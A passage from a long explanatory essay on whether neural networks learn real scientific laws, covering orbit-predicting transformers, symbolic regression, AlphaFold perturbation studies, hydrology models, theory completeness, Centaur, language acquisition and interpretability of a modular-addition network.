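They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

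*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁))

in which the force depends on one of the masses and not on distance at all.

The planets' positions alone do not reveal the size of the force, because the simulated planets do not pull on one another and a planet's own mass cancels out of its orbit. To make the test fair, the researchers included in the training data the true force at two moments of each test orbit. Only the distance changes during an orbit, so anyone with Newton's law could then calculate the force at every other moment. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion, and it did no better.

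A formula search always returns a formula, and if the numbers follow no simple rule, that formula can easily change from sample to sample. The five formulas are therefore better evidence that the network followed no simple law of force than that it contained five strange ones. The search itself worked, because it recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

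In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three leading chatbot models of 2025 an orbit with 10 of its 450 force values and asked them to predict the rest, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced these three, so the result is a weak guide to what chatbots can do now. But Newton's law must have appeared many times in the text the three models trained on, so a system can learn a law in words and still not use it when it would help.

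### Why the network fitted ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found one cause of the failure in how the network received positions. Each coordinate was rounded to one of 7,000 tokens, and before training the network has no information that token 3,000 is next to token 3,001 and far from token 6,000. After training, the researchers could read the true coordinates off the network's internal representation of the tokens with an *R*² of about 0.86. In this representation, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. A network that cannot place two bodies accurately cannot work out the distance between them, and the force depends on that distance.

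They changed the set-up in three ways, each of which adds an inductive bias:

- *Smoothness.* The network receives coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby places have similar inputs.
- *Stability.* The researchers add small random errors to the past positions during training. Otherwise the network's own small errors build up when it continues an orbit, and the planet ends up falling into the sun or flying away.
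- *Locality.* The network sees only the last two positions instead of a long history.

The reason for choosing two positions comes from Newton's mechanics. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δ*t*²

A planet that moved from 0 to 3 along a line in one time step would reach 6 in the next if nothing pulled on it. If the sun's pull reduces that by 1, it reaches 5. Two positions and the acceleration are enough to predict the next position, and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now.

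With the first two changes alone, the network predicted well but still did not learn Newton's account. When it was given 100 past positions, the researchers could recover the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.998), but the force only roughly (about 0.9). When it was given just two, they could recover the force with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The network had learned Kepler's account of orbits as ellipses from the long history, and Newton's account in terms of force from the short one.

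The Keplerian network also predicted better over long stretches, because fitting a curve to many points averages out errors. This is strong evidence against inferring from accuracy that a system has found the underlying law, since the more accurate network was not the one that had found the law of force.

The data could not have favoured Newton's account over Kepler's, either. A single planet around a fixed sun traces an exact ellipse, so both accounts make the same predictions. The same is true of the solar systems that Vafa and colleagues simulated, because the simulations left out the pull between planets. A network trained on such data can predict the orbits without representing a force. Kepler's rules are true of these systems, so the ellipses are a correct phenomenological model, like Rydberg's formula for the colours of hydrogen.

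The short-history network was Newtonian only in a limited sense. Every sun in Liu and colleagues' data has the same mass, so the network had to capture only how the pull changes with position, not how it depends on mass. Finding the force in the network's activity also isn't the same as extracting a formula from it, and the researchers note that they had to know what to look for. They regard locality as a minimal assumption because it contains nothing about gravity. But locality is still a substantial piece of physics, since choosing two positions rather than one or five requires already knowing what kind of equation governs the motion.

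### Recovering Newton's law by building in his mechanics

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, built more physics into their network and recovered the formula for gravity. They used 30 years of real positions for 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their network calculates an interaction between every pair of bodies, adds up the interactions on each body and divides the total by a number it learns for that body. This division follows Newton's second law, so the learned number acts as the body's mass. The researchers also built in Newton's third law by making the interaction of A on B equal and opposite to that of B on A. They randomly rotated the solar system during training so that no direction in space would be special.

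The network still had to learn how the interaction depends on mass and distance. Symbolic regression then tested more than 100 million formulas against the learned interaction, scoring each for accuracy and simplicity. The formula with the best score had the form of Newton's law of gravitation.

The formula was more accurate than the network it came from. The network's predicted orbits began to drift after several months. Once the researchers had the formula, they re-estimated the masses, which cut the average error in the masses from about 9% to 1.6%. With these new masses, the formula did as well as Newton's law with the true masses. The remaining errors were largest for bodies with little influence on others, such as small moons, because a body's mass can be inferred only from its pull on its neighbours. Lemos and colleagues add that the formula should hold at any scale, even for galaxies,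 whereas the network works only on cases like those in its training data.

The researchers say that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions, and Newton too relied on his laws of motion when he worked out gravitation. The comparison with the transformer counts against a simple reading of Sutton's essay, that general methods with enough data will find whatever structure a domain has. The transformer, a general method with far more data, found a way to predict, while the researchers who wanted a law had to restrict what their network could learn.

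### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Physicists know the basic forces involved but have no short formula for the shape. According to a principle named after the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, the sequence of amino acids determines the shape, which is the one with the lowest *free energy*, roughly the most stable one. One could in theory find it by calculating the energy of every possible shape, but there are astronomically many shapes, and the energy is hard to calculate accurately.

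AlphaFold 2, presented in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), uses evolutionary evidence as a shortcut to predicting a protein's structure. It collects the sequences of related proteins from many species and lines them up in an *alignment*. If the amino acid at position 85 tends to change whenever the one at position 20 does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because contact would make a change in one useful when the other changes. Many such pairs give a rough map of which parts are close together. AlphaFold can also use the known structures of up to four related proteins as templates.

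The system outputs a protein's final structure, but not which parts of the chain fold first, what shapes the chain passes through, how long folding takes or why the final shape is stable. The system could reach a correct structure through the physics of folding or through patterns in evolution and in known structures, so a correct prediction does not show that it has learned the physics.

### Evidence that AlphaFold learned something like an energy

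Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, hypothesized that AlphaFold 2 uses the alignment to find roughly the right shape, then refines that shape with something like an energy function that it learned in training. If so, AlphaFold should be able to judge a proposed shape even without an alignment.

They tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of *decoys*, computer-made candidate shapes of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, but no related sequences. They also hid the decoy's amino acids, because AlphaFold became overconfident when these matched the protein. Then they scored the decoy by AlphaFold's confidence in its output and by how closely that output resembled the decoy. The scores ranked the decoys in nearly the right order, with an average correlation of 0.925.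 The average was 0.831 for the best specialised machine-learning method and 0.760 for Rosetta, an energy function that scientists designed by hand.

Without an alignment or a template, AlphaFold mostly failed to predict the structures of the same proteins. Its predictions had an average *TM-score* of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 usually means the same overall fold. So AlphaFold could identify a good shape that it could not find, as the hypothesis predicts. Roney and Ovchinnikov also used one copy of AlphaFold to propose shapes and another to evaluate them, which clearly improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins.

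They use "energy" to mean only a score that is best near the true shape and tends to worsen away from it, not the physical free energy. AlphaFold could have such a score without having learned the physics. For example, the score might measure how well a sequence and a shape match by the standards of natural proteins, which make up nearly all of AlphaFold's training data. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, a later study of how proteins attach to a partner called LC8, takes the middle position that AlphaFold did learn an energy function, but one that probably resembles nature's only near the most stable shapes.

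### Changing the protein and keeping the prediction

One way to test whether a model has learned physics or only recognises familiar proteins is to alter a protein so that the physics changes a lot but the protein remains easy to recognise. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, did this with four newer systems, including AlphaFold 3, that predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule attached to it. Their main example was the enzyme CDK2, which holds the molecule ATP in a pocket. Positively charged amino acids in the pocket help hold the negatively charged ATP there.

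The researchers changed the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP in three ways, and ran detailed physical simulations to see whether the molecule would stay:

| Change to the pocket | Chance that ATP stays, in the simulations | What the four systems predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| All 11 replaced with the smallest amino acid | 42% | ATP in the pocket, in much the same position |
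| All 11 replaced with a bulky one that fills the pocket | 0% | ATP still in or near the pocket, sometimes overlapping other atoms |
| Each replaced with one of very different size and polarity | 0% | ATP in the pocket, often overlapping other atoms |

The change to the smallest amino acid is weak evidence against the systems, because the simulations also kept the ATP in place much of the time. The other two changes are much stronger evidence, because two atoms cannot be in the same place. Across 285 protein complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept the attached molecule in place after each kind of change in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly.

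The systems did respond to some physical changes. When the researchers made the ATP increasingly positive, AlphaFold 3 and one other system eventually moved part of it out of the pocket, but the other two hardly reacted. Masters and colleagues think the alignment explains much of why the predictions change so little. A search for relatives of the altered protein very likely returns the same sequences as before, so most of the system's input stays the same.

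Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, altered 200 whole proteins by swapping amino acids for very unsuitable ones, such as large ones that mix well with water in place of small ones that avoid it. For proteins with a single chain, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the original fold after the researchers replaced 40% of the chain. Deleting 10% of the chain also left most of these predicted folds in place. In 15 proteins known to switch between shapes, the researchers altered the parts that trigger the switch, and the predictions still barely changed.

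Feldman and colleagues did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, so nobody has observed what shapes they would take. Some could tolerate the smaller changes, but it is hard to believe that most would tolerate the larger ones. ESMFold, which does not use alignments, changed its predictions much sooner. It is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on natural proteins, so here too the better predictor responded less to what should matter. But Feldman and colleagues do not claim that ESMFold's altered shapes were right.

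In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) removed the alignments instead. AlphaFold 3's average TM-score on 400 natural proteins fell from 0.94 to 0.54. In a smaller group of proteins, adding the sequences of ten randomly chosen relatives restored most of the lost accuracy, while adding sequences from unrelated proteins did not help. *AlphaInterp* compares AlphaFold 3 to an advanced system for recognising folds, and concludes that predicting a structure from its sequence alone remains unsolved.

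These results are more consistent with the ranking of decoys than they first seem. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested an earlier version of AlphaFold on natural sequences without the alignment, whereas the later tests mostly used unnatural sequences and kept an alignment that pointed to the old shape. AlphaFold may well have learned a score that works well for natural proteins but gives little information about ruined ones. Such a score would help a biologist find the structure of a natural protein, but would be much less useful for working out what a mutation does.

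Antibodies provide a test that does not need artificial proteins. An antibody and its target do not evolve together as two parts of one protein do, so a sequence alignment shouldn't reveal where they touch. AlphaFold 3 still predicts some of these pairs almost perfectly, which could mean that it has learned some of the physics. But *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 is significantly more accurate when its training data contain a similar pair. Similarity to the training data therefore explains part of the success, though perhaps not all of it.

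### Testing a system when nobody knows the law

In their tests on orbits, Vafa and colleagues had to specify Newton's mechanics before they could check whether the network had learned it, and they list this as a limitation. An astronomer in 1650 could have tested whether the same network had learned elliptical orbits and might have been satisfied with the result. Where no law is known, as with the course of many diseases, researchers can test only for the candidate laws they have thought of.

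Researchers can detect some failures without knowing the underlying law. Masters and colleagues needed only a few well-established facts, such as that atoms do not overlap and that like charges repel. Someone unfamiliar with Newton's work could also see that a formula is unlikely to be a law if it changes with every sample. Tests like these can rule out that a system has captured how its domain works, at least in a form it uses, but they do not identify the correct account.

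The comparison method from which Vafa and colleagues recovered Newton's law did not contain that law. It looked up the two most similar cases among its examples and based its answer on them. Its answers followed Newton's law because the examples did and it had the right quantities to compare. Finding a law in a system's predictions therefore shows that the predictions follow the law over the range tested, but not that the system uses the law to make them. That may be enough for a scientist who wants to learn about planets, since anyone can now test the formula.

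Success in known domains can also give people some confidence in a method before they use it elsewhere. Vafa makes this point in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, but adds that there still seems to be a long way to go for realistic problems. The confidence carries over only partly, because Lemos and colleagues could build in assumptions they already knew were true. In a new domain the assumptions might be wrong, and the search could then return a short formula that predicts accurately but is mistaken. The researchers therefore describe their method's output as candidates for further experiments. The most useful experiments test cases unlike the data that produced the formula. Neptune was such a case for Bode's rule, and its distance counted against the rule even though astronomers had no better one.

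## What can be learned from an opaque system's results alone

Researchers who cannot interpret a network can still study its outputs and measure its performance. Sometimes this teaches little. Go professionals hardly improved while they could study AlphaGo's moves but could not query a program themselves. In other fields, the results of opaque networks have led mathematicians to a theorem and shown hydrologists that their models were missing something.

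### Suggesting a hypothesis for others to test

The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene is a ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists could accept the ring without trusting the daydream, because the evidence for it came from experiments. Philosophers of science call the stage of coming up with an idea the *context of discovery* and the stage of deciding whether to believe it the *context of justification*. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that an opaque network can be a source of ideas in the same way. If its output only suggests a hypothesis, which researchers then test by other means, nobody needs to know how the network produced it.

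Duede's clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it with *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however one moves the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric and others algebraic, and mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but had only a vague idea how. Davies and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was very probably a connection.

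They then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error. Three inputs stood out, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the *natural slope*. They guessed how it related to the signature, found knots that broke the first version of the guess, and finally proved that for every knot of a large class called hyperbolic knots

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ *c* × volume / (injectivity radius)³

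Here *c* is a fixed number, the volume measures the size of the space around the knot, and the injectivity radius describes how narrow that space is. The network does not appear in the proof, so anyone can check the theorem without knowing that a network was involved.

One could object that measuring each input's influence is already a way of interpreting the network. Duede replies that the mathematicians knew what the inputs meant from the start, and could have found the same three inputs more slowly by trying different combinations.

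Duede's other example is a network that DeVries and colleagues (2018) trained to predict aftershocks. They divided the ground into small tiles, and the network predicted which tiles would have an aftershock in the year after a large earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85. The researchers then compared the network's maps with maps of known physical quantities and found that three quantities geophysicists had not thought relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Duede thinks this improved the theory of aftershocks, and that the improved theory is supported by its physics and its own predictions.

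This case is less clear than the knots because a theory of aftershocks can't be proved the way a theorem can. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, got the same score of 0.85 from a model with only two adjustable numbers, whereas the network had 13,451. This fits Duede's account in one respect, since it means geophysicists could state and test what the network had picked up. But the network's lead mostly showed how poor the existing theory was, rather than that the network had found some intricate hidden pattern.

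In both examples, the network's score taught researchers that something was predictable, and people had to supply the explanation.

### A river that nobody measures

Duede accepts that the argument does not cover outputs that people treat as findings, and gives protein structure prediction as an example. Biologists can check a predicted structure in a laboratory. A forecast for a river without a gauge is a harder case, because nobody measures the flow. If a network predicts that such a river will flood a village tomorrow, the planner has to decide whether to believe the forecast without time to test it.

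Hydrologists get around this partly by pretending that measured rivers are unmeasured. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, used about 30 years of daily records from 531 river basins in the United States. (A basin, or catchment, is the land that drains into a river at a given point.) They trained LSTMs, networks that carry a memory of earlier inputs, on some of the basins and tested them on the others, until every basin had served as a test. They scored the forecasts with the *Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency*:

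score = 1 − (squared error of the forecast / squared error of always predicting the river's average flow)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than always predicting the average scores 0. The networks' median score was 0.69 in basins they had never seen. A well-known theory-based model scored 0.64, although the researchers had fitted it to each basin with 15 years of that basin's records. The US National Water Model scored 0.58.

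The planner therefore has some reason to trust the network, but a network with a good median score can still do very badly on some rivers. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, tested two networks on 68 US basins left out of their training. Their median scores were about 0.72, but at Blackwater Creek in Florida they scored −17 and −14, far worse than predicting the average flow every day. A planner cannot tell from the median whether an unmeasured river is like Blackwater Creek.

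A readable model could also have misled the planner. Xia tested one that follows water through connected stores, such as snow and soil, and it scored −35 at the same creek. But Xia could work out why it failed. In the unseen basins where the readable model did worst, little of the rain reaches the gauge, and the land descriptions given to the model do not show this. Because the model conserves water, it sends the surplus down the river. A planner who knows this can check whether rain in their own valley tends to evaporate or disappear underground, a check they could not have identified from the networks' scores.

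### Measuring what a theory misses

A network can also show how much a theory leaves out, even if it does not show what. Error alone is a poor measure of this. As Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out, being right 55% of the time about whether a share price will rise is an impressive result, while the same accuracy about the Earth's movements would be terrible. They therefore compare a theory with the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information:

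completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

The naive error comes from a very simple rule, such as guessing at random. Suppose it is 0.25, the theory's error is 0.15 and the best achievable error is 0.10. Then the theory's completeness is

(0.25 − 0.15) / (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.10 / 0.15 = 67%

so the theory delivers two thirds of the possible improvement. If we had compared it with perfect prediction instead, we would have got 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%, and blamed the theory for errors that no theory could avoid.

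Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table to estimate the best achievable error. In one of their studies, people tried to imitate eight tosses of a fair coin, and the task was to predict the eighth toss from the first seven. There are 128 possible sequences of seven tosses, and the data contain an average of about 164 examples of each. The table records how often people followed each sequence with heads.

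Always predicting a 50% chance of heads gives a squared error of 0.25. People tend to avoid long runs, and the better of two theories about this habit reduces the error to 0.2492. The table reduces it to 0.2441. The theory therefore achieves 0.0008 of the table's 0.0059 reduction, which makes its completeness about 14%. That is more progress than the raw errors suggest, but still low enough to show that the same seven tosses contain patterns psychologists haven't described yet.

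The opposite happened with *cumulative prospect theory*, which describes how people value gambles and allows for their giving some probabilities too much weight. Its error was 67.38, compared with 103.81 for the naive rule and 65.58 for the table, so it was 95% complete. Most of its remaining error comes from people valuing the same gamble differently. A cleverer formula with the same inputs could hardly do better, so researchers who want better predictions need to know more about each person.

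A lookup table works only when the same inputs come up many times. No two days of weather on a river are quite alike, so hydrologists have to use a network instead. The network's error is only an upper limit on the best achievable error, because some other method might do better. If the 0.10 in the example came from a network and a new method later reached 0.05, the theory's completeness would fall from 67% to 50%. A network that beats a theory shows that the theory's error can be reduced by at least the difference between them, but a network that only equals the theory does not show that the theory is complete, because both may fail to capture the same pattern.

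A theory can also achieve high completeness just by being flexible enough to fit almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports a theory's completeness together with its *restrictiveness*, a measure of how much conceivable behaviour the theory rules out. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) drew each theory's adjustable numbers from the range that earlier research considers plausible, instead of fitting them to the data. On gambles over gains, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted. A rival theory, disappointment aversion, kept 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success had come from fitting.

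### What river networks showed about hydrology

The Nash–Sutcliffe score is the completeness formula with the best achievable error set to zero. Dividing a theory's score by a network's score therefore gives a rough ceiling on the theory's completeness. For the calibrated model in Kratzert and colleagues' study, this is 0.64 / 0.69, or about 93%. The figure is rough because both scores are medians over many rivers, and it favors the calibrated model, which had used years of each river's own records.

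Hydrologists understand fairly well how water moves through a column of soil, but they had long failed to find laws for whole catchments. Some thought catchments differed too much for such laws to exist, and some thought they lacked the data to find them. *What Role Does Hydrological Science Play in the Age of Machine Learning?* (Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) argues that the networks' results refute both explanations. A network could not do well in catchments outside its training data unless catchments had something in common, and it learned what they had in common from data that hydrologists already possessed.

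They also reject the common complaint that hydrological models fail in new places because the models have too many adjustable parameters. Neural networks have far more, yet they do better when trained on many basins together than on one, while traditional models get worse. Their explanation is "bad theory", by which they mean that the structure hydrologists built into their models was limiting the models' performance.

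The argument shows that the flow could be predicted better than the theories predicted it. But a network may learn a pattern that is too complicated to write down as a theory, so the only way to show that hydrologists could have matched its predictions with a theory was to produce one.

Xia came close to doing so in November 2026. The readable model of connected stores began with 11 adjustable numbers per catchment. Xia looked for systematic errors in its forecasts, took a possible cause from the hydrological literature, added it to the model and kept it if the forecasts improved. AI agents helped with this. For instance, the early model's errors after rain depended on how wet the land had been over the preceding days, so Xia added a variable to keep track of that. In the United States the errors in spring followed the greening of the vegetation, and better treatment of evaporation turned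 out to be the most valuable change there. The final model has 35 numbers per catchment, and its median scores for years outside the training data are close to those of single networks:

| Catchments | Readable model | Two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 602 in Britain | 0.863 | 0.869 and 0.862 |
| 593 in the United States | 0.765 | 0.751 and 0.754 |
| 505 in Australia | 0.778 | 0.762 and 0.753 |

Xia used no Australian data to design the model, though its adjustable numbers were fitted there as elsewhere.

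This largely supports Nearing and colleagues, since the readable model receives the same weather data as the networks. But "bad theory" may be the wrong description, because other hydrologists had already proposed every process in Xia's model, some of them decades ago. The field lacked a good account of how the processes combine over a whole catchment. *Hydrology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar diagnosis in a different way, blaming a fragmented science that studies the parts of the water cycle in isolation.

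Averaging three networks still gives better results in Britain and the United States than averaging three versions of the readable model. The readable model also does worse than the networks in some basins left out of training, especially dry ones. A small network still sets the readable model's 35 numbers from facts about the land, so the link between a landscape and its behaviour remains partly opaque.

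Beven, a hydrologist who had long stressed how much catchments differ, doubts that better prediction always means better hydrology. *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences* (Beven, 2026) points out that the data are often wrong. Hydrologists usually infer a river's flow from its water level, and a few rain gauges have to stand for a whole catchment. In some recorded storms, more water leaves the catchment than fell on it. A network can learn such errors if they are consistent. For example, if a gauge always reads too low after snow, a network that learns this will score better than a model with the correct physics, and the difference will count against the physics in the completeness formula.

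Some evidence supports this. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* reports that forcing a model to account for all the water appears to make its forecasts worse. Real catchments conserve water, so a model that forecasts better without this constraint is probably compensating for bad measurements or unmeasured flows. But the effect seems to explain only a small part of the networks' lead. Xia's model conserves water and still matches a single network, though it too could compensate for some errors through its 35 numbers.

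Beven's suspicion is better founded for hybrid models, in which a network adjusts a physical model from day to day. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including one with deliberately absurd physics in which rain goes straight into deep storage and then rises through the soil. It found that most of the accuracy came from the network, and that the physics often added little or made the task harder. In some cases the network set the physical model's parameters to cancel out one of its stores. The accuracy of a hybrid is therefore weak evidence that the physics inside it is right.

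Beven thinks hydrologists would learn most from the catchments where even networks fail, which most papers ignore. Blackwater Creek may be an example. Both networks and the readable model failed badly there, and the descriptions of the land did not show how little of the rain reaches the gauge. Failures like this can therefore show hydrologists what to measure next.

Beven agrees that the source of a network's accuracy does not matter for tomorrow's flood warning. But it does matter for predicting what will happen after a forest is cut down or the climate changes, because a network that has learned the quirks of old gauges may be no guide to new conditions.

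### Centaur and the choices a theory gets wrong

Completeness gives a single number for everything a theory misses. Psychologists have also used a black box to find individual cases that a theory misses. People are erratic, so when a theory mispredicts someone's choice, it is hard to tell whether the theory missed a pattern or the person chose differently that time. If a black box predicts the choice correctly, the theory probably missed a pattern.

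*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a black-box model of human behavior. The researchers built it by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Given the instructions and what a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts what the participant will do next. For participants whose data were left out of the training, it did this better than established psychological models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well when researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

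In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues had another language model suggest a strategy people might be using, which was to pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. As a formal model, this rule predicted choices better than earlier models but not as well as Centaur.

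They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In many of these, people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because the best expert liked it. So people were weighing the two considerations against each other, not just using the best expert to break ties. When the researchers changed the rule accordingly, they had a rule that anyone can read and that predicted about as well as Centaur.

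This is a good example of Duede's point. Researchers used Centaur to find the cases, but the new rule can be judged without it, ideally in a new experiment.

Some psychologists object that Centaur is not a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) reports that the model could repeat back as many as 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. A theory of human memory should explain why people forget, and a system that does not forget does not explain this.

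The objection is right about what Centaur is, but it does not rule out using Centaur as Binz and colleagues did. Nobody had to understand Centaur to improve the rule about experts. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, argue that in neuroscience, too, a hard-to-understand model can help scientists understand the brain with enough work. But the digit test is a warning that Centaur can reveal what a theory misses only on tasks where it behaves like people, so researchers need to check that first.

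### What children could learn from the language they hear

Language models have given new evidence on an old question about children. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who has also argued with the computer scientist Peter Norvig about what statistical models can explain, holds that people are born with knowledge of grammar. A central argument for this, the *argument from the poverty of the stimulus*, goes roughly like this:

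1. Children learn certain rules of grammar.
2. The language they hear contains too little evidence for a learner without inborn grammar to work out those rules.
3. So children have inborn grammar.

The second premise used to be very hard to test. Now researchers can train a network that has no grammar built in on about as much language as a child hears. If it learns a rule, the premise is false for that rule. The rule is then no longer evidence that children have an inborn grammar, though they may still have one and learn the rule in a different way from the network. As with completeness, a network can set a limit in only one direction, because if it fails to learn the rule, a better learner might still succeed and show that the premise is false.

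In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested how networks learn a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", where "a" appears with a plural noun. They trained networks on 100 million words, roughly what a child might have heard by early adolescence, then trained new ones after removing every sentence containing the construction. The new networks still scored the correct form above altered versions such as "a five beautiful days". When the researchers also removed related phrases such as "a few days", the networks did worse, which suggests that they had learned the rare construction from more common ones. Linguists can take from this the hypothesis that children, who often hear "a few days", learn the construction the same way.

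The strongest reply from linguists uses the same method. *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) tested networks on harder sentences, such as "Which report did you file without reading?" English speakers understand "report" as the object of both "file" and "reading", though it appears after neither. Networks trained on about as much language as a child encounters did not learn such patterns adequately. Adding extra examples to the training text improved one of the networks considerably. That network could therefore learn the pattern, but ordinary text seems to have contained too few examples. Children learn it anyway, which is what the poverty of the stimulus argument predicts. The result is tentative, because a different network might need fewer examples.

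Chomsky also objects that language models' success reveals nothing about people, because the models would learn impossible languages, ones no human could speak, just as easily as real ones. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Anything Goes?* They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 12 languages from four language families and on impossible versions of them, made for example by rearranging the words of each sentence in ways that no human language does, and measured how well it predicted the next word. Its predictions largely, though not perfectly, separated the real languages from the impossible ones, so the objection is wrong in its simplest form.

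Yang and colleagues also changed the order of words within noun phrases, such as "these five black cats". Some orders occur in many of the world's languages and others in none. The model's word predictions did not distinguish the two groups, although its performance on a separate test of generalisation did. They conclude that the model shares some of people's biases about language, but in a weaker form. People must therefore have something extra that makes certain languages hard for them. It could be inborn grammar, a limited memory or the demands of talking in real time, and the experiment does not show which.

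## Reading knowledge out of a trained network

Hydrologists and linguists have learned a good deal just from how well networks perform. Some interpretability researchers hope to learn more by examining the internals of a successful network and working out what training put there. They have done this almost completely for a few very small networks and partly for some large ones.

### Microscope AI

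In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes what Chris Olah calls *microscope AI*. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, suggests training a network to predict a large body of data, using interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and then letting people use that knowledge themselves. People usually train systems to answer questions or act, but this network never has to do anything in the world. Hubinger warns that the post is his interpretation of Olah's views.

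Olah's example is Google Translate. Its users get translations, but a microscope would give them access to everything the network has learned about how languages work. The proposal is partly about safety, because studying a system avoids the harm it could do by pursuing goals in the world. But Olah agrees that systems that act would probably outcompete microscopes, and is more hopeful about other uses of interpretability, such as checking a system for faults before its release.

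In a thought experiment from an online forum, a society that never had a Newton has a network that predicts the positions of the planets, but its people want to know why the planets move as they do. They could query the network about how the planets would look from somewhere else, or how far away they are, but they would only get more predictions. They could also train it to write an explanation with each forecast, but training requires scoring the outputs, and only someone who already knew the law could tell which explanations were right. Even a convincing explanation might have nothing to do with how the network calculated the forecast.

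So researchers would have to study the network itself. It might not contain a law, as with the orbit-predicting transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested. Even if it did, researchers would have to recognise the law.

### A network that adds numbers on a dial

In 2023, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and several colleagues published an unusually complete account of how a network works. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the right answer is 150 − 113 = 37. The researchers trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. For a long time it did well only on those pairs, as if it had memorised them. With more training, it became almost perfect on the rest as well.

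They worked out from the weights how it does this. Given the inputs *a* and *b*, the network scores every candidate answer *c*, and the score is close to a sum of terms of the form

cos(*w* × (*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π*k* / 113

The network used five values of *k*, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its answer is the candidate with the highest score.

This works because angles repeat after a full turn, as a clock face repeats after 12 hours. Multiplying a number by *w* turns it into an angle, and the cosine of an angle is 1 if the angle is a whole number of turns and less than 1 otherwise. Here the angle is *k* × (*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113 turns. Since 113 is prime and *k* is smaller than 113, this is a whole number only if 113 divides *a* + *b* − *c*. The right answer is the only candidate from 0 to 112 that meets this condition, so all five terms are 1 for it and below 1 for every other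 candidate.

A single term would be enough in principle, but the right answer would win by very little. If the five terms count equally, some of the scores for 100 + 50 are:

| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
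| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

With *k* = 14 alone, 45 would score almost as well as 37. But a wrong answer that scores well on one term scores badly on others, and no wrong answer has a higher total than 53 does.

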